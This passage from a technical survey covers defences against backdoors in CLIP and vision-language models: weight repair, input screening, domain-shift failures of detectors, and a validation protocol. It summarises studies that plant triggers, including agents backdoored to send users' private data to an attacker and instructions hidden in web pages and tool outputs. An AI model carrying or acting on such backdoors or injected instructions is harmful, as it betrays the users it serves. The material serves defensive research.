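*GARD*, from November 2026, avoids the guess. For each clean picture, it computes two disturbances, a faint pattern over the whole picture and a square patch in the centre, that each move the picture's embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to give the disturbed pictures the same embeddings as the originals. The patch doesn't have to match the attacker's. In a test on a BadCLIP model, a patch with four times the area of the attacker's, in a different place, still raised the probability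 of the attacker's target class more than that of any other class.

Both disturbances are necessary. After repair without the patch, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and after repair without the faint pattern, BadVision succeeded 36.6% of the time. With both, every attack that Wang and colleagues tried, including four trained to withstand GARD, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

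If a developer has examples of the trigger, there is a more direct method. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, make the backdoor stronger in order to find out where it is. They fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model on triggered pictures with the attacker's captions and record how the weights change. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

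$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{+}-\theta)$$

$\theta$ denotes the poisoned model's weights and $\theta_{+}$ the copy's. The chosen $\alpha$ is the one, out of several tried, that best removes the backdoor without spoiling accuracy on a small validation set.

The method, TBAR, assumes that one direction in the space of possible weights controls the response to the trigger and has little effect on anything else. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by adding the supposed backdoor and clean parts of the weight change separately and together. The model with both parts behaved much like the backdoor-only model on triggered pictures and like the clean-only model on others, which supports the assumption for the attacks they used.

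With 1,500 triggered pairs, TBAR lowered the success rate of a patch attack on ViT-B/32 from 84.5% to 0.4%. On the larger ViT-L/14, it lowered BadCLIP's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. A simpler method, which trains the model to get the poisoned pairs wrong, did about as well after one or two passes through the data. But further passes often sharply reduced accuracy, so TBAR is easier to use safely.

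When the trigger is unknown, TBAR needs a substitute. Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed one with DECREE, and the remaining ASR on ViT-B/32 was below 1% for a patch, a blended pattern and a warp. On ViT-L/14, the patch still succeeded 15.3% of the time. They have no result for BadCLIP with an unknown trigger because DECREE fails to detect that attack. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a related method that trains on images containing a reconstructed trigger, paired with their true labels. It reports an ASR below 10% for CLIP models that had already been prompt-tuned.

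### How the repairs compare

The figures in this table are for ViT-B/32 unless noted otherwise. Wang and colleagues ran the first four methods on the same poisoned models, and the other figures come from each method's own paper. Accuracy loss is in percentage points, measured after repairing a model poisoned with a plain patch attack.

| Method | Data used | Trigger known? | ASR left, patch | ASR left, BadCLIP | ASR left, BadVision | Accuracy lost |
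|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 clean pairs | No | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% | 5.1 |
| PAR | 500,000 clean pairs | No | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% | 5.4 |
| InverTune | 50,000 clean pictures | No | 6.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% | 2.7 |
| GARD | 20,000 labelled pictures | No | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| RVPT | 16,000 labelled pictures | No | 0.05% | 2.8% | – | 0.3 |
| TBAR | 1,500 triggered pairs | Yes | 0.4% | 0.1% (ViT-L/14) | – | 2.4 |
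| TBAR with DECREE | A small clean set | No | 0.3% | – | – | 1.4 |

GARD's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Its developers ran PAR with an initial learning rate one-tenth of what Singh and colleagues recommend. PAR works by moving the model a long way, so the lower rate should weaken it badly. In its own paper, PAR cut the success rate of a similar patch attack on the same kind of encoder to 0.1%. With ResNet-50, GARD also lost more accuracy, up to 6.2 points.

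The accuracy figures favour the methods that train on ImageNet, because the test uses the same 1,000 classes. When Wang and colleagues tested how well models match pictures with full captions, GARD lowered the clean score by 2 to 8 points and CleanCLIP by at most 3. The same test showed that the other methods can leave an attack working in caption searches. After repair with PAR, BadCLIP succeeded in 19.6% of classification tests but in 99.3% of caption searches. A developer should measure the remaining ASR on the task the model will perform.

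None of the repairs takes long. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, GARD took 43 minutes, InverTune 93, PAR 148 and CleanCLIP 215.

### Keeping the repair data clean

A smaller repair set is easier to check by hand, but each mistake in it does more damage. Wang and colleagues added patched pictures with the attacker's label to GARD's 20,000 clean ones and repaired a BadCLIP model:

| Poisoned pictures added | ASR after repair |
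|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 98.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so a developer couldn't tell from it that the repair had failed. A developer who draws 20,000 examples at random from a dataset with a poisoning rate of 0.01% should expect two poisoned ones, and has an 86% chance of drawing at least one. The repair set should therefore come from a source that the suspected attacker couldn't reach, and someone should look at every picture labelled with a suspected target. GARD worked just as well without any clean pictures of the target class, so the developer can leave that class out of the repair set.

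Singh and colleagues report that PAR still works if a small amount of poison remains in the 250,000 pairs it uses for repair, which is a reason to use PAR when nobody can check those pairs properly.

### Screening inputs

Screening looks for triggers in users' inputs without changing the model's weights. It suits a model that a company can't take out of service, or can use but not retrain.

BDetCLIP, which Niu, He and colleagues presented in *Test-time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2025), compares how closely a picture matches two sets of text. A language model writes accurate descriptions of each class and altered descriptions that no longer fit. An ordinary photograph of a church matches the accurate descriptions much better than the altered ones. A photograph with a trigger patch matches both about equally, because its embedding depends mainly on the trigger.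 If the average similarities are 0.30 and 0.18 for a clean picture but 0.24 and 0.22 for a triggered one (illustrative figures), a threshold on the difference, set between 0.02 and 0.12, separates them.

This adds little computation when the model is in use. The developer can compute the text embeddings once and store them, so each new picture needs only the embedding that CLIP computes anyway and some quick comparisons. A trigger like BadCLIP's is harder to catch in principle, because it moves a picture's embedding close to those of real bananas, and pictures of real bananas do respond to changes in the text.

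A method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses the same weakness in VLMs. If a patch controls the answer, changing the question has little effect. A clean model gives different answers when asked what colour a bus is and how many people are in it, but a backdoored one may write "banana" both times. Each check needs at least one extra answer, which roughly doubles the computation for a short reply. The check should work best against backdoors that replace the whole answer. It may miss one that only turns "cat" into "dog", because the model still responds to the question, or one triggered by a word in the question, because rewording may remove that word.

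PurMM tries to correct the model's answer instead of rejecting the input. It looks for image tokens (vectors that represent parts of the picture) that receive an abnormal amount of the model's attention, and suppresses them. This is a natural defence against a patch, but there are fewer such tokens to find if a faint pattern covers the whole picture or the trigger is in the text. It could also suppress a small road sign that the user is asking about.

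BackdoorIDS works on pretrained image encoders, so it can't detect a backdoor that someone planted later through instruction data.

As with data filters, most alarms will be false when attacks are rare. For a service that receives a million pictures a day, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms. Rejecting every flagged picture may be acceptable for a photo search but not for a medical service. Running a quick check on every picture and a slow one only on those it flags saves computation. At EVO-Detect's speed of about four seconds per example, checking a million pictures would take 46 days on one graphics processor, but checking 10,000 would take 11 hours.

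### Repair, retrain or discard

The choice depends mainly on where the backdoor came from and what the developer still has.

| Situation | First choice |
|---|---|
| A downloaded encoder looks suspicious, and a similar one is available from a trusted publisher | Discard it |
| Poisoned instruction data reached a VLM | Go back to the checkpoint from before instruction tuning, filter the data and repeat that stage |
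| A team trained its own CLIP and can afford another run | Retrain from filtered data |
| Retraining is too expensive, and the trigger is known | Subtract the backdoor direction |
| Retraining is too expensive, and the trigger is unknown | Repair with checked clean pictures, and screen inputs as well |

Discarding a downloaded model takes little work if a replacement exists, and the developer does not have to prove that a repair worked. An attacker who controlled all of training may have planted more than one backdoor, and removing the one the developer noticed may leave the others in place. If the encoder is already part of a VLM, replacing it means retraining the projector and probably repeating instruction tuning, which makes repair more attractive.

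The repairs in this section are mostly unsuited to poisoned instruction data. Nearly all the experiments were on CLIP alone, but the backdoor in a VLM tuned on poisoned instructions may be in the projector or the language model. Instruction tuning also takes little compute compared with the original training, so repeating it on filtered data is usually practical.

Retraining works only if the filter removes enough of the poison. A developer who has found the trigger can search the whole dataset for it, which is more reliable than a general filter. If the trigger is unknown, the retrained model may learn the same backdoor.

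After any repair, the developer should rerun the full grid of trigger tests. Besides measuring the ASR, they should check how often the model recognises the real content of triggered pictures, because a low score means the trigger still distorts how the model processes the image. They should then train the model a little further on the team's ordinary data and measure the ASR again. If the ASR rises, the repair had only suppressed the backdoor, and replacing the model is safer.

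## Checking that a defence still works when the data change

Every defence compares suspect data or a suspect model with a reference the developer trusts, such as clean examples, a threshold, a pretrained encoder or a set of prompts. If the reference comes from holiday photographs but the real data are scanned forms, the defence may flag clean forms or let poisoned ones through.

| Reference | Defences that use it | What can go wrong in a new domain |
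|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | EVO-Detect, CleanCLIP, RVPT | Ordinary inputs look suspicious, or a repair works only on inputs like the clean examples |
| Threshold | CLIP score, AMDET, BDetCLIP | All the scores move, but the threshold stays where it was |
| Pretrained encoder | CLIP score, TraceGuard | The encoder represents unfamiliar subjects badly, so it compares pictures with the wrong neighbours |
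| Prompts | BDetCLIP, VDC | The questions or descriptions don't suit the pictures |

In the earlier illustration of BDetCLIP, a clean photograph scored 0.12 higher with accurate descriptions than with altered ones, and a triggered photograph scored 0.02 higher, so a threshold of 0.07 separated the two. If the descriptions were written for photographs, a clean scanned form might score 0.22 with the accurate ones and 0.18 with the altered ones. That difference of 0.04 is below the threshold, so BDetCLIP would wrongly flag the form as triggered.

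### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a filter's scores for clean examples follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of them. In a new domain, the clean scores are higher by one standard deviation, and the false positive rate becomes

$$P(Z+1>1.645)=P(Z>0.645)\approx 26\%$$

where $Z$ is a score from the original distribution. In a dataset of three million pairs, the filter would remove about 780,000 clean pairs instead of 150,000.

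The effect on recall depends on what happens to the poisoned examples. The next table assumes that their scores originally have a mean of 3 and the same spread.

| Change in the new domain | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 99% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Only clean scores rise by 1 | 26% | 91% |
| Only clean scores rise by 1, with a new threshold for 5% false positives | 5% | 64% |

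A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise, because nobody is likely to complain about a filter that removes very little. Recalibration, which resets the threshold using clean data from the new domain, always brings the false positive rate back to 5%. But as the last row shows, it can't restore recall if clean and poisoned examples have become harder to tell apart.

Removing a fixed share of the data instead of using a score threshold can still remove far more clean examples from one domain than from another. If half the dataset comes from the old domain and half from a new one with scores higher by 1, removing the top-scoring 5% removes about 1% of the clean examples in the old domain and 9% in the new one. Such uneven losses occurred in practice when TraceGuard removed 41% of the CC3M pairs from a mixture of clean datasets.

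### A detector that flagged almost everything

The most extreme reported failure comes from text-only agents. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors that made agents send users' private information to an attacker. They then tested a detector called Watch the Weights, which works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of change.
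2. It runs the fine-tuned model on clean calibration data and records how strongly the model's internal signals line up with those directions.
3. It flags any later task for which the signals fall outside the recorded range.

The detector caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the clean tasks in τ-Bench, where agents use software tools to serve customers, and 100% in WebArena, where they operate websites. It had perfect recall on WebArena because it flagged every task, so its flags could not distinguish triggered tasks from clean ones.

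Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench, these came from a mixture with only 70 examples of the airline tasks used in the test and at least 930 from Glaive, a general tool-use dataset, so airline tasks looked abnormal.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not confirm it by running the detector with well-matched calibration data. It also fits WebArena less well, because all 10,000 calibration examples came from agents working in WebArena itself. Task length could be another cause. If a detector checked 30 steps separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it would flag 79% of clean tasks even without any domain shift.

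Their tests of guard models, which are language models that screen text for harmful content, also gave very different results on the two benchmarks. In one attack, the team hid instructions in web pages or tool outputs so that a stronger agent would produce poisoned training examples. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples and flagged no clean ones, but it caught only 9.7% of the poisoned tool-use examples and flagged 6.5% of the clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 6.0% of clean web examples and 50.3% of clean tool-use examples. It reacted to addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in customer service.

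The hidden instructions also differed between the benchmarks, so the domain may not explain the whole gap in recall. The false alarms are clearer evidence of the domain's effect because they occurred on clean data.

These agents received no images, only tool outputs or an accessibility tree (a text description of a web page's elements). A VLM filter that learns what is normal from a small clean pool could fail in the same way, but the 97% and 100% figures do not indicate how often it would.

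### Changing the encoder

Li and colleagues tested how much TraceGuard depends on its encoder by running it on the same 19 poisoned datasets with four other public encoders, leaving all its settings unchanged. The table shows recall for three of the attacks and averages over all 19 datasets. C² Attack, one of the three, is a backdoor attack on CLIP based on confusion between concepts.

| Encoder | BadCLIP++ | C² Attack | Shadowcast | Mean recall | Mean false positive rate |
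|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.0% | 99.6% | 3.0% | 72.4% | 6.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.7% | 20.0% | 100% | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 10.3% | 0% | 100% | 28.1% | 9.1% |

Every substitute encoder did much worse on average than the default. The filter's fixed settings may suit the default because the team developed them with it. A developer who switches to a newer or more accurate encoder therefore can't assume the published recall still applies.

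Different training data can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI trained its three CLIP encoders on the same 400 million pairs, yet one detected 100% of the BadCLIP++ examples and another detected 1% of them. For three attacks, including VL-Trojan, the choice of encoder made no difference.

A developer could run TraceGuard with several encoders and remove every example that any of them flags, though nobody seems to have tested this. For 18 of the 19 attacks, at least one of the four substitute encoders found about 90% or more of the poisoned examples. For the other attack, MM-Poison, none found more than 8.4%. Combining encoders would also remove every clean example that any of them wrongly flags. With OpenCLIP, TraceGuard removed about half of the clean examples in the Shadowcast and MP-Nav datasets.

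This experiment shows that TraceGuard can fail when its encoder represents a dataset differently from the encoder its developers used. An unfamiliar kind of picture could cause the same problem, but the experiment isn't strictly a test of domain shift, because it changed the reference and kept the data the same.

Some defences still work with a poor encoder. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense*, or CGD, protects image classifiers by comparing a suspect classifier's predictions with CLIP's to separate the training pictures into clean and triggered groups. It then retrains the classifier on the clean group and makes it unlearn the triggered one. According to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), CGD cut the attack success rate to 0.7% even with a CLIP model that was only 7.5% accurate, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7%.

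The likely reason is that CGD mainly needs CLIP's prediction to differ from the attacker's label. A CLIP model that can't recognise a church is still unlikely to classify a patched church as a banana. TraceGuard depends much more on the quality of its encoder, because it uses the encoder to find the right neighbours for each example.

### Repairing CLIP with data from another source

Tests of repair methods often take the clean data from the same dataset as the poisoned data. Singh and colleagues, for example, poisoned CLIP with image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and repaired it with other pairs from that dataset. A developer who doesn't know where the poisoned data came from can't choose clean data to match.

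They also tried repairing CLIP with SynthCLIP, a dataset of computer-generated pictures and captions. The table shows the results for PAR, their repair method, on a ViT-B/32 encoder. They measured accuracy and the first ASR on ImageNet photographs, and the second ASR on a search for matching COCO captions.

| Trigger | Clean pairs | ASR, classification | Accuracy | ASR, caption search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
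| Striped patch | 250,000 from the web | 50.1% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic | 15.9% | 50.0% | 22.6% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic | 3.7% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| "Watermarked" | 250,000 from the web | 37.3% | 56.1% | 45.4% |
| "Watermarked" | 250,000 synthetic | 5.9% | 49.5% | 15.1% |

The synthetic data removed more of the backdoor than the web data did. Part of this advantage probably reflects the lower accuracy, since PAR can also remove more of a backdoor with web data if the developer lets it change the model more. When Singh and colleagues varied how much PAR could change a ResNet-50 model, the two kinds of data gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and backdoor removal, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic data. Switching to synthetic data therefore seems to lower accuracy somewhat without making the repair less effective.

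A developer who uses generated pairs also doesn't have to check 250,000 web pairs for poison, but does have to trust the image generator, and attackers can poison generators too.

*Neural Antidote* (2025) describes a repair that leaves both CLIP encoders unchanged and adjusts only the text prompts for each class. For each clean picture, it computes a faint pattern that moves the picture towards another class. It then tunes four added vectors in each class's prompt so that these patterns no longer change the classification. With 16 ImageNet pictures per class, it lowered the success rate of all seven attacks tested to below 1% on ImageNet.

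The researchers tested the repaired model on other collections of pictures without tuning it again. On ImageNet-V2, the ASR rose by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 2.55 after CleanCLIP and 3.31 after ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet-V2 is a mild test because its makers collected new photographs in much the same way as the original ones. The researchers also tested the model on sketches, artistic renderings and photographs that are hard for models to recognise, and concluded that domain shift had little effect on the defence.

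But this repair protects only a classifier with a fixed list of classes. The image encoder still contains the backdoor, so a VLM built on that encoder would inherit it.

### Evidence from image classifiers

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defends image classifiers that a developer can't or doesn't want to retrain. It places a small network in front of the classifier to redraw each picture, and it shuffles the meanings of the classifier's outputs. If the "cat" output now stands for "ship", the network has to turn pictures of ships into something the classifier labels as a cat. This forces it to change the pictures so much that few triggers survive.

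The method needs clean pictures to train the small network, and the main experiments took them from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Chen and colleagues also tried to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes:

| Pictures used to train REFINE | Accuracy | ASR, patch |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 1.05% |
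| CINIC-10 | 88.4% | 1.40% |

Changing the dataset lowered accuracy by about two points and had almost no effect on the attack success rate. The REFINE paper attributes this to labelling the training pictures with the original classifier's own predictions, so the developer doesn't need correct labels for the new data.

However, the two datasets overlap. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, made CINIC-10 by adding downscaled ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes CINIC-10 as having a "similar but different distribution" and lists 270,000 pictures in CINIC-10 and 60,000 in CIFAR-10, so about 22% of CINIC-10 comes from CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues don't mention removing the shared pictures, and they tested only one attack under this shift.

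A separate test suggests that the amount of data can matter more than a mild shift. REFINE reached 91.2% accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10, but 83.9% when trained on a fifth of it. A large collection from a similar source may therefore be a better reference than a small one from exactly the right source.

This result can't carry over directly to models that write text, such as VLMs, because REFINE depends on shuffling a fixed list of outputs and these models have no such list. CLIP used as a classifier is closer to what REFINE needs, but the developer would still have to test the defence on datasets that differ from each other more than CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10 do.

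### Fine-tuning on related text

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller tested whether clean data from a related subject can remove a backdoor. They planted one in FLAN-T5-small, a text-only model with 80 million parameters, by poisoning SST2, a set of film reviews. When the phrase "Tell me seriously" followed a negative review, the model called the review positive. They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews from Yelp or Amazon.

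| Test reviews | ASR before | After 20,000 from Yelp | After 20,000 from Amazon | After 100,000 from Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (poisoned) | 99.2% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 52.9% |
| IMDB | 72.9% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Yelp | 85.0% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 77.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 7.6% |

The fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor from working on other reviews, but much of its effect remained on SST2 reviews, the kind that had been poisoned. After training on 100,000 Yelp reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) outside SST2 was close to the 3–7% that the trigger phrase produced in a model with no backdoor, but on SST2 it was still more than 50%. A developer who used Yelp reviews both to repair the model and to test it would think the repair had nearly worked.

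Raghuram and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in SST2. If those words are rare in the clean data, fine-tuning can't fully undo the link. The subject of the reviews doesn't explain the result, because SST2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews.

Fine-tuning on clean data that match the poisoned data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned WebArena agent on clean examples from the same source as the poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They had poisoned 25% of the agent's training data, compared with 5% of the positive reviews in the film-review experiment, and this higher share may have made the backdoor much harder to remove.

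Both experiments used text-only models, and the film-review model only had to choose between "positive" and "negative", so their ASRs are a poor guide to the ASR of a patch trigger in a VLM. A developer could still make the same mistake with a VLM. If an attacker plants a patch in cartoons and the developer repairs and tests the model with photographs, the test may miss a backdoor that still works on cartoons.

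### How much has been measured on multimodal models

There is little evidence that defences for models that use both images and text generally fail under domain shift. Li and colleagues measured two weaknesses in TraceGuard: its dependence on the encoder and its uneven false positives when clean datasets are mixed. They didn't measure how recall changes when the same attack moves from one kind of picture to another. In tests of CLIP repair with unfamiliar data, the attack success rate rose slightly or even fell, usually with some loss of accuracy.

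No comparable tests seem to exist for several of the defences that look most vulnerable to a change in data. These include using EVO-Detect with clean examples from the wrong domain, using BDetCLIP with unsuitable descriptions, and repairing a VLM with pictures unlike those that carried the poison. That they will fail is inferred from how they work, the arithmetic of thresholds, and results on text-only agents.

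The inference is stronger for false positives than for recall. Any fixed threshold gives the wrong false positive rate if clean scores move, whatever the model. Recall also depends on how the shift affects poisoned examples, and a shift could make them easier to find. A defence may still work on new data, but developers have good reason to test it there before relying on it.

### A validation protocol

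A developer can check a filter in six steps. The same steps work for a repair, where the developer measures the ASR after repair instead of the filter's recall, and for an input screen, where the developer measures the share of triggered inputs caught.

1. Divide the data into domains by source, style, subject and language, and hold out one whole domain at a time. A random split isn't enough, because it puts similar pictures from the same website on both sides. The developer sets every threshold and chooses every encoder and prompt without using the held-out domain.

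2. Plant harmless poison in the held-out domain. It should include a patch, a faint pattern, a text trigger and some clean-label examples. The poisoning rate should be realistic, because local-density detection and TraceGuard can both behave very differently at different rates.

3. Measure recall and the false positive rate for each domain. With 1,000 clean examples, a false positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 300 poisoned ones, a recall of 90% has a margin of about 3.4 points.

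4. Train one model with the defence and one without it, and measure the ASR of both in the held-out domain. Some triggers barely work on unfamiliar pictures. If the undefended model has an ASR of 2%, a low ASR in the defended one is no evidence for the defence.

5. Recalibrate with clean examples from the held-out domain and measure again. If this fixes the false positives and recall stays high, the developer needs only a separate threshold for that domain. If recall is still low, the developer should try another encoder or another kind of filter.

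6. Repeat the tests with an attacker who knows the encoder, the prompts, the threshold and the results for each domain. This attacker would put the poison where recall is lowest and alter it to resemble clean data there.

The supposedly clean examples used for recalibration need careful checking. Suppose the developer sets the threshold to flag 5% of them, but 10% are poisoned and all of those score above the clean ones. The threshold then falls in the middle of the poisoned scores, so about half of similar poison passes the filter.

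The last step also needs a comparison with an undefended model, because changes that help an attack evade a defence can also weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues altered only the pictures in MP-Nav to evade TraceGuard, recall fell from 100% to 75%, but the attack's success rate without a defence also fell, from 94.3% to 3.9%. Altering the pictures in a backdoor attack on image search lowered recall from 100% to 16.9%, while that attack's success rate without a defence fell less, from 26.5% to 14.8%. The team designed these changes against TraceGuard's default encoder, so a developer who chooses a different encoder should repeat this step.

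The results can go in a table like this one. The first two rows use the figures from the threshold example, and the last column assumes 1,000 planted examples.

| Held-out domain | False positives and recall, old threshold | False positives and recall, recalibrated | Recall, adaptive attacker | ASR without and with defence | Poisoned examples left after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 5% / 91% | 5% / 91% | … | … / … | 90 |
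| Scanned forms | 26% / 91% | 5% / 64% | … | … / … | 360 |
| Cartoons | … / … | … / … | … | … / … | … |

In this example, only an attacker who used scanned forms would get more than 300 patched pairs past the filter, and 300 have been enough to put a backdoor in CLIP. The developer could keep the old threshold for forms, even though it removes a quarter of the clean ones, add a second filter, or take forms only from suppliers whose data someone has checked. After adding a data source or changing the encoder, the developer needs to run the protocol again for the domains affected.
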